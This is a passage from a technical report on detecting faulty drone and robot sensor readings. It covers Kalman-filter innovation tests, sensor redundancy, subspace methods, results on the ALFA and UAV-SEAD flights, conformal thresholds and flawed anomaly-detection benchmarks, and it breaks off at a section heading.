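This test covered unfamiliar scenes, not broken cameras. A sharp image of a snow-covered road could score badly just because the training images contained no snow. The researchers recommend driving more cautiously when an image is unfamiliar, which would also be a reasonable response to a dirty lens.

### Physical models

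A physical model uses the laws of motion and the machine's other measurements to predict what a sensor should read. It doesn't need recordings of past flights, but it has to be accurate, and the engineer has to know how large its errors normally are. A drone's Kalman filter already makes such predictions, and the one in ArduPilot rejects any measurement that differs too much from its prediction (this difference is called the innovation).

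The general version of this test can handle several measurements at once. With the innovations in a vector ν and their expected variances and covariances in a matrix S, the score is:

q = ν<sup>T</sup> S<sup>−1</sup> ν

*IMU-Free Body-Frame State Estimation with Sparse Scene Flow for Quadcopters* (2026) applies this test to the innovations of its filter. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, q follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of measurements, so it has mean n and variance 2n. The engineer picks an acceptable false alarm rate and looks up the corresponding limit on q. For one measurement, q is the squared innovation divided by its variance, so a limit of three standard deviations corresponds to q = 9, which good readings exceed about 0.27 per cent of the time. For two measurements, the limit with the same false alarm rate is 11.8.

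The covariances matter because an error in the prediction affects every innovation. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.8 metres for the predicted height and 0.9 metres each for the barometer and the satellite receiver. If both instruments read three metres above the prediction, q is 2.5, because the prediction could easily be wrong by that much. If one reads three metres above it and the other three metres below, q is 22, far over the limit. Separate tests on the two instruments would accept both readings in either case.

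A physical model, or even a simple physical rule, can reveal an error that a range check would miss. Werner (2025) points out in *Applications of Robust Statistics in Autonomous Driving* that a wrong measurement may lie well within the usual range and become visible only as a residual from a model. In one of the flights that Kabaoglu and Sariel labelled as anomalous, the drone lost height while its thrust was increasing, which pointed to a mechanical or electrical problem.

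Passing the test is weak evidence that a sensor works. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), which uses the chi-square test to look for forged satellite signals, interprets a pass only as insufficient evidence of an attack. The result also depends on S, which is hard to get right. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that error sizes vary between devices, change over time and depend on calibration, and that manufacturers often publish only averages, if anything. If an engineer sets the standard deviation at twice its true value, an error has to be twice as large to trigger an alarm.

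A deeper problem with using the filter's own prediction as the reference is that each prediction builds on the previous estimate, which bad measurements may already have contaminated. Werner describes how this contamination can spread to later states. A slowly developing fault can therefore make the prediction drift with it.

The approach works very well for some abrupt faults. *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors* (Strack van Schijndel, Sun and de Visser, 2021) used a Kalman filter to estimate how effectively each of a drone's rotors was working, based on rotor speed, gyroscope and accelerometer data. A statistical test then identified the failed rotor. In recordings of real flights with 26 propeller ejections, the method found every failure within 30 to 130 milliseconds and raised no false alarms. However, losing a propeller changes a drone's motion violently, so these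 results are weak evidence of how quickly the method would find a drifting sensor.

### Other sensors

A direct comparison between two sensors needs neither past flights nor a model of the machine's motion. It does assume that the sensors measure the same or related quantities and don't fail together. For two height readings z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> with independent random errors of standard deviation σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>, the score is:

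|z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>| / √(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>²)

If the barometer's standard deviation is 0.8 metres and the receiver's is 1.5 metres, the denominator is 1.7 metres. A limit of three standard deviations therefore allows a difference of 5.1 metres. This check catches a constant bias or slow drift if it is large enough, but misses any error that the two sensors share.

Comparing two sensors can reveal a conflict but not which sensor is wrong, as with the 737 MAX. A third sensor often makes it possible to tell. If the three read 50, 60 and 61 metres, the first is probably wrong, because the other two differ by only one metre. This reasoning fails if two sensors have the same problem, like the iced lidars, or if all three readings are far apart.

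The University of York guidance therefore recommends that designers list every sensor on the machine, mark the redundant ones and, if there are too few, calculate additional "virtual" signals from a physical model. For an underwater glider, the program can calculate the buoyancy force from the vehicle's volume and the density, pressure and temperature of the water. A virtual signal can serve as the third sensor, but it will be wrong whenever one of its inputs is wrong.

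*A Structured Sparse Subspace Learning Algorithm for Anomaly Detection* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that automatically finds the odd signal among several related ones. It takes the latest 100 samples of the signals, subtracts each signal's mean, and fits a subspace. The first direction of the subspace captures the trend that the signals share, and the remaining directions capture departures from it.

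In ordinary PCA, every direction generally mixes all the signals, so it is hard to tell which signal caused a departure. He and colleagues add a penalty to the directions that remain after those describing the shared trend are set aside. The penalty pushes each signal's weights in these directions towards zero unless they are needed to describe the data. A signal's anomaly score is the average absolute value of its weights in the remaining directions. With five signals and one direction for the shared trend, four directions remain, so the program averages four weights for each signal.

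The method was tested on five altitude signals from each of two real drone flights. In some stretches, a signal called "navalt" followed a different trend from the other four. Without labelled training data, the method achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.988 on the first flight and 0.984 on the second, compared with 0.940 and 0.954 for the best of three competing methods. When it detected 97 per cent of the anomalies, its false alarm rate was 3.8 per cent on the first flight and 1.0 per cent on the second. It took about a millisecond per window on a laptop.

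This is much closer to what a drone operator needs than a single score for the whole sample. But the same signal was anomalous in both flights, and the researchers left cases with several bad signals for later work. Some signals also appear, from their names, to be filtered or corrected versions of others, so the test may not have involved five independent sensors.

Preparing the data this way hides two kinds of fault. Subtracting the mean removes any constant bias. He and colleagues also suggest dividing each signal by its standard deviation, which is zero if a sensor has been stuck for the whole window. The program would need a separate check for signals that don't change.

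### Conflicting results on the ALFA flights

ALFA, the small set of fixed-wing flights mentioned earlier, is the closest thing to a common test for these methods. *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) used 22 flights that included eight types of actuator failure. Its method models the relation between linked inputs and outputs, such as the commanded and measured roll angles. It updates the model during the flight using recursive least squares, which adjusts the fit after each new reading without starting again. A large departure from the model triggers an alarm.

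This approach combines two references. The program learns from past behaviour, but only from the current flight. It looks for a relation between command and response, similar to one a physical model would describe. It therefore needs neither training data from normal flights nor a model of the specific aircraft. A fault that develops slowly enough could become part of what it learns.

Precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of faults that the program found) were both 88.23 per cent. This corresponds to 15 out of 17, so one more missed fault would have lowered recall by about six percentage points.

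Later studies report much higher scores. Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder on normal data and then fitted a modified SVDD to its reconstruction errors. The modified version counts whether a training sample falls outside the boundary but not how far, which makes outliers less influential. The area under the ROC curve was 1.00 for all eight fault types they tested. Plain SVDD scored between 0.62 and 0.98 on some of them, and the other standard methods had trouble with a stuck aileron, one of the control surfaces that roll the aircraft. After an aileron stuck, many reconstruction errors were as small as in normal flight. The control system may have hidden the fault by compensating for it, an effect that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TGTV*.

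In *Diffuse to Detect*, Gong, Du and You (2025) also trained only on normal data. Their program adds a little random noise to the sensor data and uses a neural network to estimate that noise. The estimates follow the expected random pattern for normal data but deviate from it systematically for abnormal data. The better of two versions scored 0.99 out of 1 on ALFA for F1, which combines precision and recall. The paper also claims no false positives, but the reported precision of 0.99 means that about one alarm in 100 was false.

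*AeroTSBoost* reports very different results. It measures the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and roughly equals the share of anomalous windows for random guessing. On ALFA flights held out of training, PCA without labels scored only 0.22, while guessing would score about 0.18.

| Method | Training data | Result on ALFA |
|---|---|---|
| Keipour and colleagues | None before the flight | Precision and recall 0.88 |
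| Chen and colleagues | Normal only | Area under ROC curve 1.00 |
| Gong and colleagues | Normal only | F1 0.99 |
| PCA in *AeroTSBoost* | Unlabelled | AUPRC 0.22 |
| *AeroTSBoost* | Labelled | AUPRC 0.93 |
| Wang and colleagues | Labelled | AUPRC 0.98, F1 0.92 |

The studies use different measures, so the results in the table can't be strictly ranked, but a gap between nearly perfect and barely better than guessing still needs an explanation. Chen and colleagues and Gong and colleagues selected signals they expected to be informative, whereas *AeroTSBoost* kept 443 channels. Irrelevant variation in hundreds of channels could easily prevent PCA from detecting a fault. The studies also differ in their models and in how they divided the flights into training and test data, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

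The faults in ALFA are engine failures and stuck control surfaces, so none of these results shows that a method can recognise false sensor data. When the engine fails, working sensors correctly measure the aircraft slowing down. These faults are mostly events that are true but rare, in the terms used earlier.

Gong and colleagues came closer to testing for sensor faults with a second data set, BASiC. It consists of 70 simulated flights and covers failures of the GPS receiver, accelerometer, gyroscope, compass, barometer and remote control. Their better version reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94. An earlier detector had found every failure, but nearly half its alarms were false (a precision of 0.54). These figures combine all the failure types, so they don't show how well either method detects barometer failures.

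### Weaker results on natural faults

The UAV-SEAD flights are a harder test because their faults were unplanned. *AeroTSBoost* compares its supervised detector with several methods trained without labels, using flights held out of training. About 7 per cent of the windows in the whole collection were anomalous, so random guessing would score an AUPRC of roughly 0.07. PCA scored 0.19, an isolation forest (which looks for samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest) scored 0.21, a sequence autoencoder scored 0.22, and the supervised detector scored 0.64.

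The unlabelled methods therefore found some real signal, but an operator relying on them would face many false alarms or missed faults. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to them. About 6 per cent of the training windows in the main split were anomalous, and the paper doesn't mention removing these before training. The methods might have worked better if trained only on normal data. The test also used ordinary PCA, so it doesn't show how well an L1 method would do.

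Altitude faults were the hardest to detect, even with labels. The supervised detector's AUPRC was 0.10 for them, compared with 0.66 for faults in external position data, such as position estimates from cameras. Altitude faults filled only about half as many test windows, and rarer faults tend to have a lower AUPRC, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kabaoglu and Sariel describe several ordinary causes of wrong heights. Weather and airflow from rotors can change the pressure at the barometer, and water or glass below the drone can cause false readings from a distance sensor. They also found that altitude anomalies tended to be brief, totalling about 26 minutes across 78 flights.

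The signals the supervised detector relied on can help in designing checks that don't need labelled examples. Signals from the controls and actuators accounted for 34 per cent of the improvement in its decisions, and signals from the state-estimation filter, including innovations, for another 17 per cent. Comparing what the autopilot commanded with what the drone did seems at least as informative as looking for strange values in individual sensors.

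### A barometer stuck during a climb

Suppose a drone takes off and climbs steadily at one metre per second. Its barometer works until the drone reaches 50 metres, then keeps reading 50. The satellite receiver continues to give the correct height. With one sample per second and no random noise, the four references give these results:

| Reference | 10 seconds after the fault | 70 seconds after the fault |
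|---|---|---|
| Rest of this flight (L1-PCA) | Residual 5.9 m; at most 1.1 m for good samples | Residual 24 m; up to 14 m for good samples |
| Past flights, barometer only | Looks like hovering | Looks like hovering |
| Past flights, barometer and receiver | Reconstruction error 7.1 m | Reconstruction error 49 m |
| Filter that gets height only from the barometer | Innovation 1.2 m | Innovation close to zero |
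| Receiver | Difference 10 m | Difference 70 m |

L1-PCA detects the problem at first, because 50 good samples outweigh ten bad ones. After 70 seconds, the bad samples outnumber the good ones and have tilted the line from 45 to 57 degrees. About three quarters of the bad samples now fit better than the last correct one. One round of Liu and Pados's reweighting barely moves the line, because the line passes almost exactly through one bad sample, which therefore gets a huge weight. Including earlier flights in the data would prevent this.

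Whether a comparison with past behaviour reveals a fault depends on which readings the engineer includes in the input. If a barometer sticks at one height, an autoencoder that receives only barometer readings can rebuild the signal accurately, because its training data included many stretches of constant height. A simple autoencoder that receives heights from two instruments detects the fault because the two always agreed in training.

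The filter gives the most worrying result. If it corrects its height estimate by 0.3 metres and its climbing speed estimate by 0.05 metres per second for each metre of innovation, the innovation grows to 2.2 metres within five seconds. It then shrinks, because each accepted reading makes the filter lower its estimate of the climbing speed. With an expected error of one metre, the innovation never reaches the three-metre limit. Ten seconds after the fault, the drone is at 60 metres, but the filter estimates that it is at 50.8 metres and almost stationary. If the operator has commanded a steady climb, the flight software may respond by increasing the thrust.

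The filter's data still contain evidence of the fault. In a well-tuned filter, innovations vary randomly around zero, but here ten in a row have the same sign. The chi-square test can use this if the program adds up q over the ten readings. The total is about 32, which exceeds the limit of 27 for ten degrees of freedom at the same false alarm rate as before. Feeding the receiver's height into the filter would also help, because the two innovations would then pull the estimate in opposite directions.

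Comparing the barometer directly with the receiver gives a difference above the 5.1-metre limit after six seconds. This comparison can't show that the barometer is the faulty instrument, but a downward-facing laser could do so over level ground. If the laser also reads 56 metres, the barometer disagrees with both other instruments.

Many drones don't have all three instruments available at once. In the UAV-SEAD collection, satellite positions cover only about four and a half of the 52 hours of flight, because most flights were indoors. Barometer heights cover about half the flight time, and distance sensors cover nearly all of it. On an indoor flight, the program would have to compare the barometer with the distance sensor and use the thrust commands or the accelerometer to decide between them.

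## Turning a score into an alarm

In the stuck barometer example, each check raised an alarm only when a score passed a limit, called the threshold. If an engineer sets the threshold too low, the true alarms are hard to find among the false ones, and if it is too high, the program misses faults. Without labelled faults, it is hard to know where to set it.

### Why an alert value is not a probability

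ACE's alert value runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the probability that a reading is wrong. The tensor algorithms' rescaling gives at least one reading the maximum of 1 even when every reading is correct.

Other methods share this problem with ACE. *Beyond Validity* (2026) notes that most anomaly scores have no calibrated statistical meaning, and Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) make the same point about thresholds in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. A method may rank readings very well, but an engineer can't tell from its scores how often a given threshold will flag good readings by mistake.

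An engineer can't tell how far to trust an alarm from the false alarm rate alone. Suppose a drone's program checks 100 readings a second with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which produces a false alarm about every ten seconds. Suppose also that one reading in 100,000 is bad and that the program catches 95 per cent of bad readings. In 100,000 readings, which take about 17 minutes, it raises about 100 false alarms and on average 0.95 true ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are true.

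Bayes's theorem gives the share of alarms that are true:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of readings that are bad (the base rate), d is the share of bad readings that the program catches, and f is the false alarm rate. With d and f unchanged, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Bad readings | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
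| 1 in 20 | 98% |

The base rate in the last row is close to that of the UAV-SEAD collection, so a detector could do very well on those flights and still be useless on a fleet with rarer faults.

Counting single readings makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because many faults last for a while. A barometer that sticks for ten seconds gives 1,000 bad readings at this rate, and the program needs to catch only some of them. It could wait for three alarms in a row before reporting a fault. This would cut false alarms to about one in a billion readings only if good readings triggered alarms independently of one another, and they don't, because a single gust can disturb hundreds of consecutive readings.

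### Ranking a new score among stored ones

Conformal anomaly detection lets an engineer choose the false alarm rate in advance. Despite its name, it isn't another way of calculating a conformity score. It takes the scores from almost any method and converts them to a common scale. In what follows, a high score means a bad fit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the machine in normal operation and divide the recordings into two parts.
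2. Fit the scoring method to one part, then freeze it.
3. Score the readings in the other part, the calibration data, and store these scores.
4. Score each new reading and compare the result with the stored scores.

The comparison gives a p-value. With n stored scores, it is:

p = (1 + number of stored scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 stored scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The program raises an alarm when p is no higher than a chosen level α. For a good reading, the probability of an alarm is then at most α.

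The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n stored scores and the new one is equally likely. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. The new score then has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank from highest to lowest. If it is the k-th highest, k − 1 stored scores are above it and its p-value is k/(n + 1). An alarm therefore requires k to be at most α(n + 1). No more than α(n + 1) ranks meet this condition, so the probability of an alarm is at most α(n + 1) × 1/(n + 1) = α. Ties can only make alarms less likely, because a stored score equal to the new one raises the p-value.

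Unlike the chi-square limit on innovations, this argument doesn't need Gaussian errors, but it does need a frozen scoring method. A method fitted to the stored readings would usually fit them better than new ones, so good new readings would look suspicious. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in a popular software library are incompatible because their scores don't come from a fixed function after training. ACE's tensor scores have a similar problem, because the algorithms refit and rescale them for every batch. The residual that Liu and Pados use could work if the engineer fits the L1 subspace to some flights, freezes it, and measures how far samples from other flights lie from it.

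Conformal detection is also a normal-only method, since someone has to confirm that the calibration data is normal. Suppose five of the 999 stored scores come from an unnoticed fault and are higher than all the others. If the fault returns, its p-value can be as high as 0.006, so a program with α set to 0.001 may miss it.

### Limits of the guarantee

With 999 stored scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which a reading gets when it scores higher than all of them. At 100 readings a second, an α of 0.001 allows six false alarms a minute. Allowing only one an hour requires an α of 1 in 360,000 and at least 359,999 stored scores, which is an hour of normal data. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe ways to use scarce data better, such as fitting the method several times and scoring each reading with a version that didn't learn from it. These methods have weaker guarantees. Fitting a smooth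 curve to the stored scores allows arbitrarily small p-values, but gives up the guarantee for finite samples altogether.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and the actual set may give a higher false alarm rate. If the program raises an alarm whenever a reading scores higher than all 999 stored scores, there is about a 14 per cent chance that its true false alarm rate is more than twice the intended 0.1 per cent. This matters for a drone that uses the same stored scores for years. A correction can make the limit hold for, say, 90 per cent of calibration sets, but it makes the program less sensitive.

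The guarantee limits false alarms, but not missed faults. Even a scoring method that output random numbers would satisfy it. With α at 0.001, that method would flag 0.1 per cent of good readings and the same share of bad ones. The number of faults the program catches depends on how well the scores separate bad readings from good ones, and an engineer can't measure that without some known faults.

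An operator may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of good readings that trigger one. If α now stands for the acceptable share of false alarms, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the actual share at or below α, on average, for a batch of m readings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the readings with the k smallest p-values.

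Suppose the operator accepts that 10 per cent of alarms will be false, and checks 100,000 readings after a flight. The procedure can flag a single bad reading only if its p-value is at most one in a million, which requires almost a million stored scores. A barometer that sticks for ten seconds is much easier to detect. If 950 of its 1,000 bad readings get a p-value of 0.001, along with about 99 good ones, the procedure flags all 1,049, and about 9 per cent of these alarms are false. In a demonstration on the public Shuttle data set, with a target of 20 per cent, Hennhöfer and colleagues found 99 per cent of the anomalies, and 18 per cent of the alarms were false. During a flight, a program has to decide on each reading before it has the later p-values, and the versions of the procedure designed for this are more conservative.

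### Why flights break exchangeability

Readings from a flight fit the assumption of exchangeability poorly, because their order matters and conditions change. Suppose all the stored scores come from hovering, when the barometer and the satellite receiver never differ by more than two metres. In a fast climb the receiver lags, and the two regularly differ by three metres even though both work normally. Every such reading gets the smallest possible p-value, so the program could raise an alarm on almost every reading of the climb instead of on one in 1,000.

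Matching the conditions solves only part of the problem. Readings taken a hundredth of a second apart are closely related, so false alarms tend to occur in clusters. The average false alarm rate over many flights may be about right even if most flights have no false alarms and a few have hundreds.

If the mix of conditions has changed, the program can give the stored scores different weights. Suppose 10 per cent of them come from climbs, but the drone now spends half its time climbing. Each climbing score should then count five times as much as before, and each of the others a little more than half as much. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works only if the stored data cover the new conditions and what counts as normal in each condition hasn't changed. The program usually has to estimate the weights, and the guarantee is then no longer exact. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection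 with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) also uses weighted scores to set alarms on signals that aren't exchangeable.

### Combining evidence over time

A run of slightly unusual readings can be stronger evidence than one very unusual reading. A conformal martingale accumulates this evidence by treating the p-values as a series of bets against normal operation. One version starts with a stake of 1 and after n readings has:

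M<sub>n</sub> = ε p<sub>1</sub><sup>ε−1</sup> × ε p<sub>2</sub><sup>ε−1</sup> × … × ε p<sub>n</sub><sup>ε−1</sup>

The engineer chooses ε between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5, each reading multiplies the stake by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by five, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. If the p-value of each good reading is uniform between 0 and 1, regardless of earlier readings, the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches a level λ is then at most 1/λ. An engineer who sets the alarm at λ = 100 therefore accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long the stream runs.

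Three consecutive p-values of 0.01 raise the stake from 1 to 125 and trigger an alarm, whereas a single p-value of 0.001 raises it only to about 16. The method is therefore better at detecting stuck or drifting sensors than isolated spikes.

It has a serious weakness on long flights, because the stake usually shrinks while the readings are good, even though the bet is fair. With ε at 0.5, the stake typically falls by about 18 per cent per good reading. After an hour of good readings at 100 a second, it is so small that a sensor fault producing p-values of 0.01 would take about seven minutes to trigger an alarm. The software that Hennhöfer and colleagues present includes a version that repeatedly restarts the betting, which makes it more sensitive to late faults while keeping the limit on false alarms.

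Related readings are a problem here too. If a gust gives ten good readings in a row a p-value of 0.05, the stake grows by a factor of 3,125 in a tenth of a second, because the program counts one disturbance ten times. Even a justified alarm shows only that the data have changed, not why. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) analyses how far the p-values depart from a uniform distribution after such a change, which can help establish when the change happened.

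### Conformal detectors for cars and robots

Researchers at Vanderbilt University were among the first to apply these ideas to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical machine. Their paper *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a program for monitoring neural networks that classify what a machine perceives. The program calculates a p-value for the input paired with each possible label, such as "stop sign", and keeps every label whose p-value is above a chosen level. If one label remains, the program accepts it, and if several remain, it raises an alarm. If none remain, it reports this separately, because the input may be unlike anything in the training data.

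The monitor was tested on German traffic signs and on data from a robot's navigation sensors. The error rates matched the chosen levels, with few alarms. But the monitor measures confidence in a classification, and the tests included no deliberate sensor faults. A damaged camera could in principle produce an image that the network misclassifies with confidence.

Feiyang Cai and Koutsoukos also applied conformal detection to the camera of an automatic braking system. Their program scored each image by an autoencoder's reconstruction error and combined the resulting p-values with a martingale. A later detector replaced the autoencoder with a memory bank, a small set of typical training images, and scored each new image by its distance from the most similar one in the bank. In the driving simulator CARLA, 141 images were enough to represent about 2,000.

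The memory-bank detector takes the harmonic mean of the p-values in a sliding window, n/(1/p<sub>1</sub> + … + 1/p<sub>n</sub>), and compares it with a critical value. Its developers chose the harmonic mean because it doesn't require independent readings. Ten p-values of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.05, so a brief disturbance doesn't grow into overwhelming evidence as it does with the martingale. However, a long run of mildly unusual readings doesn't produce strong evidence either.

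The researchers trained the detector on simulated daytime drives in light rain. It flagged all 74 test drives in heavy rain and none of the 26 normal ones. It also flagged every drive in fog, snow or darkness, though it took longer than the autoencoder to react to snow. In another test, painted lines on the road misled the car's steering. The detector flagged all 105 of these drives. Of these, 64 ended in a crash, typically about 60 time steps after the alarm. The other 41 alarms were correct in that the lines were unusual, but the car got round the corner safely.

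A test on a small racing car was harder and more relevant. The car's lidar sometimes failed to register reflective walls, so the steering software received readings of open space where there was a wall. At its best settings, the detector warned of about 75 per cent of the 55 crashes, on average 14 time steps ahead. It also raised false alarms on about 18 per cent of the 181 runs without a crash, which makes roughly 41 correct warnings and 33 false ones.

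A limit on the false alarm rate per window can allow a much higher rate per run. One setting used windows of 20 lidar scans and a limit of 0.0005 false alarms per window. A run of 410 scans contains 391 such windows, so a run can average 0.2 false alarms even if the guarantee holds. An operator should therefore ask for a limit per flight or per hour.

### Adapting the threshold during operation

A program can also adjust its threshold as conditions change. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) introduces a method of this kind for robots, though it is used for prediction rather than fault detection. It draws a region around a predicted position, and the region should contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time, such as 90 per cent.

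AdaptNC builds on an earlier rule that changes the permitted share of misses, α<sub>t</sub>, after every prediction:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>t</sub>)

Here α is the target share of misses, err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α<sub>t</sub> by 0.009 and enlarges the next region, while a hit raises it by 0.001 and shrinks the next region. The changes cancel out when one prediction in ten misses. AdaptNC runs several copies of the rule at different speeds and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It also refits the shape of the region from time to time, since a drone in a steady wind makes errors mostly in one direction. After each refit, it replays recent data to adjust the threshold to the new shape.

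Tumu and colleagues ran three simulations, each 50 times for 6,000 steps, with a target of 90 per cent:

| Simulation | AdaptNC | Adaptive threshold only | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot locating itself by radio signals | 90.6% | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Robots moving among one another | 91.6% | 80.0% | 3.0% |
| Drone with weakening actuators | 92.5% | 87.4% | 60.1% |

Each figure is the share of outcomes that fell inside the region. The fixed threshold, which relies on exchangeability, failed badly in two of the three simulations. For the drone, AdaptNC's regions were also about a tenth the size of those from the method that adapted only the threshold.

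However, on about a quarter of the steps AdaptNC gave a region too large to be informative. If such regions always contain the outcome, coverage on the remaining steps was about 87 to 90 per cent. Tumu and colleagues argue that an unlimited region is a useful sign of a major change, and that the robot can then switch to a safer controller.

The paper's abstract lists sensor degradation among the tests, but no sensor wears out in any of them. The closest case, which this report classes as interference, is the radio simulation, where the signals fade and fluctuate in ways that the robot's position estimate doesn't account for.

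The adaptive rule would be risky as a fault alarm because it depends on feedback that a fault detector lacks. A robot can soon compare its predicted motion with where it actually went, but a program that flags a barometer reading usually gets no confirmation of whether the reading was wrong. If the program treated every alarm above the target rate as a mistake, it would keep raising its threshold until a stuck barometer no longer set off the alarm. The rule may also adapt too slowly. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that after a series of severe errors, a machine's state can diverge faster than the rule adapts.

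### Credit for a whole event after one hit

Published test results can make detectors look much better than they are. One common cause is point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomalous event as detected if the detector flags any of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the original reason, which is that one alarm is enough for a human operator to inspect the event and find the rest. This makes sense when a person is looking through records, but it greatly favours long events.

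Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, and the barometer is stuck for 1,000 of them. A detector that ignores the data and flags 1 per cent of readings at random will almost certainly flag at least one of the stuck readings. On average it flags ten bad readings and 90 good ones, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Point adjustment then counts all 1,000 bad readings as detected, which raises precision to 0.92, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.96.

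Point adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors, in one example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) from an F1 of 0.32 to 0.85. Kim, Choi and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that random scores could match the best published methods when point adjustment was used. They also found that without it, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods, which casts doubt on the methods as well as the measure.

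### Thresholds chosen with the test labels

Many studies also try a range of thresholds on the test data and report the one with the highest F1. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, calls this the standard protocol. It shows how well a detector could do with an ideal threshold, but an operator has to choose the threshold before the faults occur. *PaAno* (2026) lists threshold tuning and point adjustment among the practices that have made sophisticated methods look more effective than they are. Its own comparison tuned every method's settings on a separate part of the data.

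Measures that cover all thresholds avoid this choice, but one of them, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on the base rate. The drone program in the base-rate example has an area of at least 0.949, although almost all its alarms are false. The area under the precision-recall curve does reflect how rare the anomalies are.

Lyu tested the measures that have replaced point adjustment by using them to score detectors with no skill, such as one that outputs random numbers. The main test used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly. The table shows the share of series on which a no-skill detector reached at least 90 per cent of the best real detector's score.

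| Measure | One attempt | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close to an anomaly | 11% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, an ROC area that tolerates small timing errors | 4% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, the precision-recall equivalent | 2% | 8% |

None of the new measures is easy to fool with one honest attempt, but they differ sharply when a researcher runs a detector many times and reports only the best result. With a single anomaly in a series, a random detector's ROC area varies widely around 0.5, so the best of 41 attempts may well look excellent. Its precision-recall area stays close to the share of anomalous readings, here typically 0.34 per cent, so a researcher gains little by repeating the attempt. VUS-PR was less robust on the Numenta benchmark, where the best of 41 attempts succeeded on 25 per cent of series. Lyu recommends that researchers disclose the number of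 attempts and prefer precision-recall measures.

### Flawed benchmarks and simple methods

Better measures can't make up for a poor test set. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) identified four common flaws in popular benchmarks: trivial anomalies, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies that tend to come at the end of a recording. They solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark (86.1 per cent) with one line of code each. A fixed limit on the jump from one reading to the next was enough for 193 of them.

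Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series, so their one-liners aren't working detectors. But they show that doing well on these series is little evidence that a method is powerful. In about half of NASA's series, the anomalous values differ from the rest by several orders of magnitude. In others, a changing signal suddenly becomes constant, and a check for three equal values in a row finds the anomaly.

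Some NASA recordings also consist mostly of one long anomaly, which violates the usual assumption that good data outnumber bad. In one Yahoo series, the labels mark one sudden drop as an anomaly but not an almost identical drop nearby. If a detector correctly flags both, the second counts as a false alarm.

More recent comparisons have often favoured simple methods. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports that ordinary linear regression, which predicts each reading from earlier ones, consistently beat recent deep-learning detectors and needed far less computation. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) summarises earlier work that corrected for flaws in evaluation and found that a PCA method with simple rescaling of its errors outperformed both complex networks and other simple methods.

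*Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) compares results on the UCR archive, which Wu and Keogh created to avoid the flaws they had found. Three well-known deep-learning methods scored between 19.0 and 27.6 out of 100, while several methods from other studies scored between 41.6 and 72.8. The paper also found that changing how a network divides up a recording can improve the deep-learning results, so the low scores may partly reflect how researchers applied the networks. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it is still unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

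These results make it plausible that a subspace method such as ACE's could compete with much larger models. They don't show that it would work on a drone, where PCA did only a little better than guessing on the *AeroTSBoost* tests. A fair test would set the threshold using some flights, then measure false alarms per hour, faults caught and detection delay on others. It would also need many hours of flying, because even if a detector raised no false alarms in the roughly 50 hours of normal flight in UAV-SEAD, its true rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as one about every 17 hours.

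## Errors and manipulation that still conform

A conformity score measures disagreement with a reference, so it can't reveal an error that agrees with the reference. A better threshold doesn't help, because such an error gets the same score as a good reading. An error can agree with the reference if most of the sensors go wrong together, if the error grows so slowly that the reference follows it, or if the reference came from bad data. All of these can happen by accident, and an attacker may be able to cause them deliberately.

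### Two wrong sensors outvote a good one

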